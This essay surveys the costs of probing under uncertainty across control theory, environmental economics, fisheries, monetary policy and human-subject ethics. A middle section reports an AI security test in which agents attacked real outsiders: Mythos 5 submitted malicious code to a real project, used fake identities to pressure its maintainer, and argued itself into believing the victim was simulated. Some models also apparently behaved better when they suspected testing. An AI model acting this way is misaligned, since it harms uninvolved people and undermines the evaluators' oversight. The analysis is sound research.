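Overestimating c is less dangerous than underestimating it. If the true c is 1 and the agent uses 25, it probes with u² = 1 and incurs a total cost of 51 instead of 19, a loss of 32. If the true c is 25 and the agent uses 1, the loss is 160. At worst, overestimating c stops the agent from probing, which limits the total cost to 100, while the loss from underestimating it has no limit. A designer who is unsure therefore has a reason to set the agent's c high. At 100 or above, however, the agent never probes, and the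 turn-off returns.

Someone who sees an open-ended world as a larger dual control problem can treat c as another unknown. The total cost depends on c only through its average. If the agent thinks c is 1 with probability 90% and 100 with probability 10%, the average is 10.9, and the best u² falls from 9 to about 2. But the agent can't improve this estimate by watching its own costs. Somebody has to tell it about the harm, or it has to look for harm in places its task gives it no reason to check.

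### What irreversibility adds

Some harm also removes later choices. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, worked out what this adds to the price of an action. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument for an owner who can preserve or develop a piece of land in each of two periods. Nobody can undo development, and the owner learns the land's future value at the start of the second period. The two choices are worth

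Preserve now: B₁(0) + E[ max{B₂(0), B₂(1)} ]

Develop now: B₁(1) + E[ B₂(1) ]

B₁ and B₂ are the benefits in the two periods, where 0 means the land is preserved and 1 means it is developed. E is the average over what the owner might learn.

Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself among them, replaced the uncertain benefits with their averages and so put max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]} in the first formula. This is certainty equivalence applied to land. It undervalues preservation by

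option value = E[ max{B₂(0), B₂(1)} ] − max{ E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)] }

The option value is never negative, because an owner who chooses after seeing the facts does at least as well on average as one who chooses before.

Suppose a valley yields 50 in each period if the owner develops it. If the owner preserves it, it yields 40 now and either 90 or 0 later, with equal probability.

- Developing now is worth 50 + 50 = 100.
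- An owner who preserves now and uses averages expects 45 from later preservation and 50 from later development. Preserving now therefore seems to be worth 40 + 50 = 90.
- An owner who preserves now and decides after learning the value gets 90 half the time and develops for 50 the other half. Preserving now is then worth 40 + 70 = 110.

The option value is 20, enough to make preservation the better choice. It depends on both learning and irreversibility. If the owner will learn nothing, developing now is worth 100 and preserving is worth 90. If the owner could restore the valley at no cost, developing first would be worth 50 + 70 = 120, so there would be no reason to wait.

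Under the cautious law, a controller weakens its input because squared costs penalise a spread of outcomes, and it does so even in the last period. Fisher's owner, by contrast, cares only about average benefits and waits because a better-informed choice is coming. In the last period, the owner takes the option with the higher average. The controller's weak input also cuts off its information, whereas the owner receives information by waiting.

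But an agent may have to probe to get the information. Suppose the owner can learn the valley's value only by test drilling, which does lasting damage worth D. Preserving the valley and test drilling is then worth 110 − D, which beats immediate development only if D is below 10. An owner who doesn't count D will drill no matter how large D is.

The preference for keeping options open has exceptions. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) finds that some conclusions change when an owner can develop land to any degree instead of all or nothing. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another. Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit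 analysis, gives the example of global warming, where delay may allow irreparable damage, although acting early may waste money that can't be recovered.

The same chapter describes a 2002 study by Bulte and colleagues of forests in Costa Rica. Uncertainty about the forests' value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In this case, at least, leaving out such benefits was a larger error than ignoring uncertainty.

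### Penalties for lost options

Fisher's formula requires an owner to list what the land might turn out to be worth. An agent in an open-ended world often has no such list for the things its probes might damage. Between 2018 and 2020, AI researchers proposed penalising an agent for losing options, whatever those options might be worth.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a measure called relative reachability. It compares the state after an action with a baseline, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

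penalty = (1/N) · Σ max{ 0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s) }

The sum runs over all N states s, and R(x, s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, from 0 (never) to 1 (at once). For simplicity, let R be 1 for any state the agent can reach. Suppose a room has 20 possible states, and a vase is intact in 10 of them. Breaking the vase puts those 10 out of reach, so the penalty is 0.5. Moving a chair that the agent can move back has no penalty.

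This measure gives every state equal weight, whether it contains a vase or a hospital's records. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used goals instead of states, in a method called attainable utility preservation:

adjusted reward = R(s, a) − (λ/Z) · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing) |

In this formula, R(s, a) is the ordinary reward. Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could pursue an extra goal i after taking action a, and Qᵢ(s, nothing) is how well it could do so after doing nothing. Z puts the sum on a standard scale, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

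Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of three extra goals after doing nothing, but 10, 9 and 4 after a certain probe. The differences add up to 7, so if Z is 30, the penalty is 7λ/30, or about 0.233λ. If the probe has an expected net gain of 15, it is worthwhile when λ is 50, because the penalty is about 11.7, but not when λ is 100 and the penalty is about 23.3.

The designer doesn't have to guess which goals matter. In small grid worlds, the agent behaved cautiously but effectively even when the researchers generated the extra goals at random, because an action that destroys something usually makes many goals harder to achieve. Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tried the method in SafeLife, a larger game based on Conway's Game of Life. With only one random goal, the agent avoided many side effects and still completed its task.

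The absolute value in the formula can penalise an agent for learning. An informative experiment makes the agent better at pursuing many goals, so if the agent calculates each Qᵢ from its hyperstate, it incurs a penalty even when the experiment harms nothing. Relative reachability avoids this by penalising only losses, but it also lets the agent gain power over its surroundings without penalty, which Turner and colleagues wanted to discourage.

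Both penalties also depend on the agent's own model. If the model doesn't predict that a command will delete a colleague's files, neither penalty counts that risk. Some harms also leave nearly every goal achievable. An agent that deceives a stranger or wastes the stranger's afternoon may lose no options, so a penalty for lost options would hardly count the harm.

### Experiments on fisheries

People who experimented on ecosystems have also faced the problem of how to count the harm a probe does. In the 1970s, the fisheries scientists Carl Walters and Ray Hilborn applied dual control to salmon fishing. Walters and others developed the idea into active adaptive management, in which managers choose policies partly as experiments. In passive adaptive management, they follow the best current model and learn from whatever happens.

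Walters and Hilborn used the Ricker curve, which relates the number of fish left to spawn, S, to the number that return in the next generation, R:

R = S · e^(a − bS)

The parameter a describes how productive the stock is at low numbers, and b describes the effect of crowding. If the fleet always leaves about the same number of fish, S, its records are enough to estimate a − bS for that S, but not a and b separately. A controller's data have the same limitation when it follows a fixed feedback rule.

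For example, suppose that 2 million fish spawn in every generation and 5.44 million return, so the fleet catches 3.44 million. These figures fit any values of a and b with a − 2b = 1, where S is in millions. If a = 1.2 and b = 0.1, the fleet should leave 5 million fish to spawn and could then catch 5.07 million per generation. If a = 2 and b = 0.5, it should leave 1.44 million and could catch 3.74 million.

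Managers could find out how strong crowding is by leaving 5 million fish to spawn for one generation, which cuts that generation's catch by 3 million. If crowding is weak, larger catches make up for this within two generations. If it is strong, only 3.03 million fish return. The total loss is then about 4.9 million fish, and at an extra 0.3 million per generation the fleet needs about 16 generations to recover it. Walters and Hilborn calculated in 1976 that experimentally increasing the number of spawning sockeye salmon in Canada's Fraser River would be worthwhile.

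Their calculation counts only fish, leaving out what a crew loses by going without most of its income for a season. The people who give up the catch may not be the ones who benefit later.

In 2007 Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts to apply adaptive management, from desert fish to the Great Barrier Reef. Most had failed, meaning that managers never carried out an experiment, and the few experiments that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. Walters gave three main reasons: agencies lacked the money for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and few people would take on the hard work of planning and leading an experiment.

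These reasons are institutional, but an earlier review by Walters (1997) also described disputes about the expense and risk of probing. Managers considered experiments too costly or too risky for sensitive species. Some proposals set one ecological value against another, because restoring the ecosystem would threaten an endangered species that had prospered under the old management. A better estimate of how the ecosystem works would not settle such a dispute, because people disagree about what the cost function should contain.

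Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer found a similar shortage in 2013. Of 1,336 articles on adaptive management, 61 claimed to put it into practice. They covered 54 projects, of which only 13 had published monitoring data. Agencies don't publish everything they do, so the true number may be higher.

Fisheries managers mostly probed too little, partly because the people a probe would have harmed could object beforehand. A software agent can log its results with little effort and doesn't need a budget approved, so it faces fewer obstacles to running an experiment that harms someone else.

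### A test whose effects left the test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had agents try to break into a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, it left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected.

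In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The agent was exploring, because it kept trying new routes after the intended ones had failed. This was not a probe in Feldbaum's sense, though, because the agent was trying to complete its task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it seem that no permitted route existed. The task rewarded success and did not count effects on outsiders. The institute also never told the agent not to deceive people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

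The test was itself a probe, which the institute ran to learn what the models could do. The institute had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable with earlier models. The probe became riskier as the models became more capable, and the institute concedes that it did not revisit its judgment quickly enough.

An omission from the task does not fully explain what Mythos 5 did, because the model could recognise the harm. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the run with simulated tools and stopped it just before the model submitted the code. They then edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. When about four were added and the model was asked directly, it said more often than not that an attack would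 do harm and was outside the task. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by saying that the maintainer was simulated. One reason it gave was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers also use such files. All the clearly invalid arguments the researchers found were for the maintainer being simulated rather than real. They call this "motivated reasoning", but they lack the information about training needed to confirm its cause.

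The more confident an agent is that a person is simulated, the less harm it counts when it attacks them. If an attack would do damage worth 1,000 to a real person, an agent that is 95% sure the person is simulated should still count an expected loss of 50. If it argues itself up to 99.9%, the expected loss falls to 1. The cost function may still be good, but the agent has reduced the expected loss by changing its beliefs.

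Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of the correction matters. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), a news site's account of the company's assessment, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points in the run. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people, the figure fell to 13%. In replays from the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, and in 5% when the edits showed that the developers were real. The institute made its edits when the model was about to submit the code, so the two sets of results are compatible if considering harm changes what the agent does only before it commits to a plan.

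Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common this behaviour is. They recorded how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the task, and what the models wrote when they did not.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
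| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model can have a low rate without giving weight to the harm. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but mainly because it met or expected practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where attacks are easier. The newer Anthropic models also had low rates, but they suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested, and they may have behaved well for that reason. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its rate may not show how it would act on the real internet.

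Such incidents seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts, mostly from the company's own testing and training, found four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, and no others as severe. In all four, the model had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Even an agent that correctly counted harm to outsiders could have caused such harm, because it would have had false information about whether there were any outsiders to harm.

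The institute's main response was to limit what an agent's actions can affect. It now requires a specific justification for internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions outside the task during a test. These limits can work even when the agent's cost function miscounts the harm an action does, but tighter limits also make a test less realistic, so evaluators may learn less from it.

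## Probing people and other agents

The maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had nothing to do with its task. In many other tasks, the agent is trying to learn about people, for example how customers respond to a price or which argument changes a voter's mind. Unlike the plant in a control problem, people may foresee a test, or guess its purpose and behave differently. They may also object to being tested, so the agent may need their permission.

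### When people act on what they expect

Economists encountered the problem of anticipation in the 1970s, when many hoped to steer national economies with control theory. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that this would fail even if a government knew exactly how the economy worked and everyone agreed on its goal. Control theory assumes that a system's state depends on current and past decisions, but people in an economy also act on what they expect the government to do next.

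Two periods are enough for the proof. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, and people respond with decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone wants to maximise S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂). People's decisions follow

x₁ = X₁(π₁, π₂)

x₂ = X₂(x₁, π₁, π₂)

The difference from a plant is that x₁ depends on π₂, a policy that still lies in the future. Suppose the government waits until period 2 and then picks the best π₂. People have already made their first decision, so the government treats x₁ as fixed. Its condition for the best choice is

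∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)·(∂X₂/∂π₂) = 0

Kydland and Prescott call such a policy consistent, because each decision is the best one when the time comes to make it. But a government that fixed π₂ in advance would also count its effect on x₁, which adds a term:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)·(∂X₂/∂π₂) + (∂X₁/∂π₂)·[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)·(∂X₂/∂x₁)] = 0

The two conditions agree only if the added term is zero. That happens if people's first decision doesn't depend on the policy they expect, as in a plant, or if changing that decision wouldn't affect S.

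One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody should build houses. Suppose living there is worth 10 to the owners, a flood would do damage worth 50, and levees would cost taxpayers 30. Once the houses exist, building levees costs less than letting the houses flood. Owners foresee this and build, which leaves society 20 worse off than if the land had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would build houses there, so none would flood.

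Dynamic programming, the method behind Feldbaum's controller, leads to the levees because it assumes that each later decision will be the best one at the time. The government considers every future consequence each time it decides, so the fault is not short-sightedness or ignorance.

### Inflation and the Lucas critique

Kydland and Prescott's main example concerns inflation. In their model, unemployment u falls below its natural rate u\* only when inflation x is higher than people expected:

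u = u\* + λ·(xᵉ − x)

Here xᵉ is expected inflation and λ is a positive constant. Suppose u\* is 6%, λ is 0.5, and the loss is u² + x². If people expect no inflation and the central bank delivers none, the loss is 36. But the bank could then do better with surprise inflation of 2.4%, which would cut unemployment to 4.8% and the loss to 28.8. People who understand the bank's aims will expect it to inflate, and their expectations are correct only when inflation is 3%. At that rate the bank has no reason to go higher or lower. Unemployment is still 6%, but the loss is now 45.

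Suppose the bank had first tried to learn λ with a probe, raising inflation by one point without warning, and unemployment had fallen by half a point. That measurement would be accurate, but only for unexpected inflation. If the bank then made the extra inflation its regular policy, people would come to expect it and unemployment would return to 6%. Repeating the probe would make the estimate more precise, but the bank still couldn't use the effect to keep unemployment below 6%.

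Robert Lucas had published the general form of this objection in 1976. People choose their best response to the policy they face, so changing the policy also changes the responses economists have measured. In *Rules, Discretion, and the Role of the Economic Advisor* (1980), Lucas concluded that economists can hope to predict the effects only of rules that are fixed, well understood and relatively permanent. A probe is usually temporary, and people often don't know its purpose. To learn how people would respond to a rule, an agent has to announce the rule and keep to it until they believe it, so the experiment takes more time and resources.

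Kydland and Prescott also considered a government that estimates people's responses, adopts the best policy for those estimates, and then estimates again. In some of their models this process never settled and made the economy less stable, but in most it settled on the consistent policy, as it does in the inflation example. There, the bank's best choice is 2.4 + 0.2·xᵉ, where xᵉ is the expected rate. If people start by expecting no inflation and then expect whatever rate they saw last, the bank chooses 2.4%, then 2.88%, then 2.98%, approaching 3%. A bank that adapts at every step therefore ends with a higher loss than one that keeps inflation at zero.

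### A central bank that experiments

Kydland and Prescott concluded that control theory could not apply to economic planning when expectations are rational. But an agent that doesn't know whether people will anticipate its policy can treat this as one more unknown. Cogley, Colacito and Sargent (2005), in *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation*, gave a central bank two models, both fitted to American data from 1948 to early 1963:

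Samuelson–Solow: U(t) = 0.0023 + 0.7971·U(t−1) − 0.2761·π(t) + noise

Lucas: U(t) = 0.0007 + 0.8468·U(t−1) − 0.2489·[π(t) − v(t−1)] + noise

U is the gap between unemployment and its natural rate, and π is quarterly inflation. The bank plans an inflation rate v one quarter ahead. The public expects that rate, and actual inflation equals v plus noise. In the Samuelson–Solow model, planned inflation lowers unemployment, and a permanent one-point increase in it eventually lowers unemployment by about 1.4 points. In the Lucas model, only unplanned inflation affects unemployment, so the bank should plan for zero inflation.

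Both models fit the data almost equally well. The bank assigns probability α to the Samuelson–Solow model, so its hyperstate consists of U and α. Cogley and colleagues compared two banks that both minimise the discounted sum of half of U² + 0.1·v². One solves the full Bellman equation, which includes the effect of today's policy on tomorrow's α. The other chooses its policy as if α would never change, but still updates α when new data arrive.

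The difference in value between them was never more than about 0.000025, on total losses of roughly 0.005 to 0.035. Preventing a permanent unemployment gap of 0.05 percentage points, starting from no gap, would be worth about the same. Deliberate experiments shortened the median time to identify the true model by about 10%, or two years on average. These are some of the results when unemployment starts at its natural rate:

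| True model | Probability the bank first gives it | Median quarters to learn, with deliberate experiments | Median quarters without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samuelson–Solow | 1% | 247 | 267 |
| Samuelson–Solow | 50% | 39 | 45 |
| Lucas | 1% | 97 | 107 |
| Lucas | 50% | 87 | 93 |

In the version published in 2007, Cogley and colleagues attribute the small gain to random shocks, which are large enough to provide plenty of unintentional experiments. The bank also learns from its own policy. If it leans towards the Samuelson–Solow model, it raises and lowers inflation to counter unemployment and sees whether that works. If it is nearly sure of the Lucas model, it keeps planned inflation close to zero and has to wait for shocks to learn more. A bank that is wrong about the Lucas model takes more than 60 years to find out, even with deliberate experiments. This is close to a turn-off, but caused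 by confidence rather than caution.

The gain from experimenting also depends on how much weight the bank gives to inflation. It rose significantly when that weight went from 0.1 to 1, then fell at much higher weights. When the Lucas model was true, the bank that didn't experiment had higher average inflation over ten years, in some cases by about 40%.

These results support the view that anticipation only makes the dual control problem larger, since the Lucas model is a hypothesis about people who anticipate. However, the public in both models knows the planned rate before it takes effect, so the bank can't surprise them and the temptation in Kydland and Prescott's example never arises. The bank also knows every coefficient and that one of its two models is true. Cogley and colleagues acknowledge that broader and vaguer doubts would make the problem substantially harder.

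They also quote two economists who opposed such experiments altogether. Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote that nobody experiments on a real economy just to improve an estimate. Lucas thought that large social experiments "are best admired at a distance", and that economists should have some confidence in a programme before running it at their neighbours' expense. This objection would remain even if experiments were worth more than the bank's calculation suggests, because it concerns who bears the consequences.

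### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An agent can influence people without setting any policy, simply by telling them what it expects. A navigation app that predicts a clear road may fill it with cars. Juan Perdomo and colleagues named this performative prediction in 2020. If D(θ) is the distribution of outcomes once people have reacted to a model θ, two kinds of model are of interest:

- A stable model is the best one for the data that it produces itself, so retraining on those data leaves it unchanged.
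- An optimal model has the lowest loss of all when the loss includes people's reactions to it.

Suppose a clinic publishes a predicted waiting time of θ minutes. A longer prediction keeps some patients away, so the actual wait is 60 − 0.5·θ. If the clinic first predicts 60 minutes and then publishes the latest wait each day, its predictions go to 30, 45, 37.5 and 41.25, and settle at 40, where the prediction matches the actual wait. But if patients react more strongly and the wait is 100 − 1.5·θ, predictions that start at 50 go to 25, 62.5 and 6.25, and keep swinging further from 40.

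A forecast of 40 is correct under both rules. It would also be correct if patients ignored the forecast and always waited 40 minutes. A clinic that has always published 40 therefore has a perfect record but doesn't know how patients would react to any other number. A controller with a fixed feedback rule has the same gap in its knowledge. To learn more, the clinic would have to publish a number it expects to be wrong.

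In the clinic, the stable forecast is also the most accurate one. In the inflation example, 3% inflation is stable because the bank's choice is best given what people expect and people expect what the bank chooses, but zero inflation would be better. Retraining finds only the stable point, so an agent that wants the better one needs a model of how people react to its policy as a whole.

### Agents that model each other

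Such a model is harder to build when the other party is as capable as the agent and is also modelling the agent. Suppose two agents play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other follows some fixed strategy. Both are learning, so neither strategy is fixed, and neither agent's hypothesis class contains the truth about the other. If both add hypotheses about opponents who learn in this simple way, both become more sophisticated learners, and their expanded hypothesis classes still don't contain the truth.

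AIXI has the same problem. Its own choices are not computable, so its hypothesis class does not include a world that contains a second AIXI. In such a world, AIXI's beliefs lack what game theorists call a grain of truth, which means that they give the true world zero probability.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes idealised agents that do have it. Each agent treats itself as part of the universe it is trying to predict, so it forms beliefs about its own future actions as well as its observations. To include other agents of the same kind, the paper uses a reflective oracle, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. Its answers stay consistent when agents ask about each other. With a grain of truth, the agents' predictions converge on what happens. The paper proves that each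 agent eventually follows a policy that is nearly the best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions that nobody takes, as with AIXI's dogmatic prior.

These agents can also learn about others from their own choices. Suppose two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns 0. If an agent thinks its copy will make the same choice with probability q, then by this reasoning cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperation is better when q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Causal decision theory, the more usual reasoning, recommends defection at any q because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.

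This matters for probing because a controller learns nothing about a plant from an input until the plant responds. But if an agent decides to defect once to see how its copy reacts, the decision itself is evidence that the copy is about to defect too. Both then earn 1, and neither learns how the other would have responded to an unprovoked defection.

The theory shows that agents can predict each other without contradiction, but it describes ideal agents, because no computer can implement the reflective oracle exactly. Developers do deploy many agents built on the same base model, one of the sources of similarity that Meulemans and colleagues mention.

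### Games and commitment

Control theorists can reply that their subject always included anticipation. Kydland and Prescott's second condition is the solution of an optimisation problem in which a government chooses its whole plan in advance. Chatelain and Ralf (2020), in *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy*, point out that control theory by then included dynamic games, in which one player can lead and others respond. They credit Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz with describing time inconsistency in 1973, before economists did. In their view, Lucas and Kydland and Prescott drew false general claims from valid results, which delayed the use of newer control methods in economics by at least a decade. Economists accepted feedback policy again after 1993, when John Taylor proposed a simple rule for how a central bank adjusts its interest rate.

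The reply rebuts the claim that control theory can't apply at all. But an agent whose actions people anticipate has to choose a rule, not just an action, and people have to believe that it will follow the rule. The government in the flood-plain example might pass a law against building there. A software agent might publish its policy and let outsiders inspect its records. The infra-Bayesian agent described earlier could handle a predictor of its own policy, but the researchers had told it how accurate the predictor was.

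Commitment also conflicts with learning, because an agent that promises never to change its behaviour can't use what it learns from a probe. It can instead commit to a rule for responding to each possible result, as long as it can list the results in advance. In an open-ended environment it often can't, so it has to leave itself some discretion, and other people will take that discretion into account.

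People can also refuse to take part. *Bayesian Incentive-Compatible Bandit Exploration* (2015) studies a planner that can recommend actions to a series of users but can't make them comply. Each user wants the best result for themselves and gains nothing from what later users learn. The planner can still get them to explore because it knows things they don't.

Suppose restaurant A is equally likely to be worth 2 or 8 to every visitor, while restaurant B is worth 4 on average. The first user picks A, and only the app learns the result. If A is worth 2, the app sends the second user to B. If A is worth 8, it still sends the user to B with probability p, to find out what B is worth. A user sent to B can't tell which reason applies. On average, A is then worth

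(2 + 8p) / (1 + p)

This is no more than 4 if p is at most 1/2, so the user has no reason to ignore the advice. With p = 1/2, the second user can expect a meal worth 5, the same as the average value of choosing A without the app.

The experiment therefore doesn't lower anyone's expected result. Yet when the app has found that A is worth 8, it sends half of the users in that case to B, which has an expected value of 4. *Fiduciary bandits* proposes a stricter rule, under which a system may never recommend an action that, given the system's information, is worse on average than what the user would get without it. In this example, the app could then send a user to B only if A had turned out badly. Theories of this kind depend on tightly structured assumptions about what users know, which *On Incentivized Exploration beyond Bayesianism and Full-Information* (2026) tries to relax. Users' willingness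 to follow advice also doesn't amount to consent to an experiment, since the app works by hiding the reason for its recommendation.

### Consent, risk and benefit

Systems that experiment on people are already common. Meyer's *Ethical Considerations When Companies Study – and Fail to Study – Their Customers* (2018) reports that by 2016 Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year on its products. Most are A/B tests, which show different users different versions at random. In *Exploring or Exploiting?*, Bird, Barocas and colleagues (2016) asked what changes when an AI system decides by itself what to test and on whom. They were particularly concerned about transport and healthcare, on which large populations depend. They judged such systems by three principles from medical research: respect for people's autonomy, minimal risk, and a fair distribution of that risk.

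Consent is difficult to obtain because nobody can describe an autonomous system's experiments beforehand. In a clinical trial, patients can read the researcher's plan and refuse to take part, but an autonomous system chooses each test based on the results of the last one. Users learn little about what will happen to them from a general notice that "we may test new features". Asking them before each test would make the system unusable and might change the behaviour under study.

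The distribution of risk is a separate problem, because a cost function adds up everyone's gains and losses. Suppose a navigation app sends 10,000 of its million drivers down an untried road, where each loses 10 minutes. The information gained then saves every driver 6 seconds a day. The total time saved equals the total time lost after one day, but the drivers sent down the road need 100 days to get their 10 minutes back, and a tourist among them who used the app only once never does.

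*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, 2018) treats exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and measures how the presence of a majority affects the results for a minority. The harm to the minority is large in the worst case. But if users are varied enough, an algorithm that always takes the action it currently estimates to be best has almost no such effect, because their variety supplies the information the algorithm needs, much as disturbances do in a plant. Where users are too similar for this, a system that looks for information that is easy to get may test people who have no alternative, because they are the least likely to leave.

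The benefits may not go to the people tested either. Meyer describes an experiment in which the casino company Caesars set out two groups of slot machines, identical except that one kept 5% of what players put in and the other kept 7%. Players used both equally, so Caesars made 40% more from the second group. It then used what it had learned from the players to take more of their money, by changing all its machines to 7%.

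### The Reddit experiment

All three problems arose in April 2025, when the moderators of the Reddit forum *Change My View* disclosed an experiment on its users. Over about four months, researchers from the University of Zurich had posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there to test whether AI could change people's minds in a real discussion. Some of the accounts they used claimed to belong to a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts.

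The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. The researchers said they had checked the comments for harm and that a realistic test required users not to know. A university ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the protests, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

Their defence shows how anticipation and permission conflict. If users had known about the test, they might have argued differently, so the researchers would have learned less. Experimenters therefore have a reason not to tell people about a test, and that reason is strongest when people would react most to finding out, possibly because they object. The Reddit users bore the risk of deception, while any benefit would have gone mainly to the researchers and the public.

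*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) later measured the effect of covert persuasion by a chatbot. The eight-week experiment divided 3,160 participants into three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

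| Kind of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) | Change on a yes-or-no question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Covert, over eight weeks | 0.034 | 1 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 |

The open conversation had more than ten times the effect of the covert arguments. Part of this gap may be due to how rarely the covert arguments were made, since the subject had to come up naturally first. But the covert effect is a more realistic measure of what a deployed chatbot could do, because users can refuse an openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments which assign people to such conversations probably overstate the political risk. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, is about ability in direct conversation, so its result is compatible with the small covert effect.

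The small effect weakens the objection that covert probing greatly changes people's views, but one point among 100 million users would still be about a million people. The result has less bearing on consent, because the Reddit users complained that researchers had deceived them, whether or not anyone changed their mind. It also casts some doubt on the need for secrecy, since people can know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still show a large, measurable response.

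### What the rules cover

The Common Rule, the main set of American rules for research on people, followed the scandals of twentieth-century medicine. Before each study starts, an independent board checks that people give informed consent, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, and that subjects are chosen fairly. The board can waive consent in some cases, such as when the risk is minimal and the research would otherwise be impracticable.

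As Meyer explains, much company testing falls outside these rules. They apply to studies that a federal agency conducts or funds, although most universities extend similar review to all their research. They also define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A test that a company runs only to improve its own product doesn't count as research, even if users experience it exactly as they would a research study. The definition would cover a university study like the one on Reddit, but not the same test run by a company only to improve a chatbot.

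An AI agent's probes will usually fall on the company's side of this line. An agent that varies its messages to learn which ones a customer answers is doing its task, and nobody intends to publish the results. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, Linnet Taylor's essay in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that regulators should widen their definition of experimentation to include such testing, which is often invisible to the people involved. Otherwise, people's protection depends more on the experimenter's purpose and funding than on what happens to them.

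### The harm of not experimenting

Meyer argues that the usual debate overlooks the people who live with untested policies. Suppose an employer wants staff to save more for retirement and considers sending them a letter about what colleagues of the same age save. The letter might encourage or discourage people who save little. Few people will object if the employer sends it to everyone, but many will complain about being experimented on if the employer sends it to a random half of the staff to test whether it works. Meyer calls this the A/B illusion, because both choices expose people to an untested letter, but only the experiment shows its effect.

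The value of testing the letter can be calculated much as it would be for a plant. Suppose the company has 10,000 employees, and the letter is equally likely to raise or lower average saving by $200 a year. Sending it to everyone has an expected gain of zero and an even chance of reducing total saving by $2 million a year. Testing it on 500 people for a year puts at most $100,000 of saving at risk. If the test gives the right answer, the employer can use the letter only if it helps, for an expected gain of $1 million in each later year.

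Meyer and Christopher Chabris concluded, in an article summarised in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Clinical Research* (2015), that an experiment without consent is sometimes more ethical than imposing one option on everybody. The argument is strong when the experimenter could properly have given either version to everyone and has no good reason to think one is worse. It is stronger if the people tested will share in the benefit, as employees would here, unlike the casino's customers.

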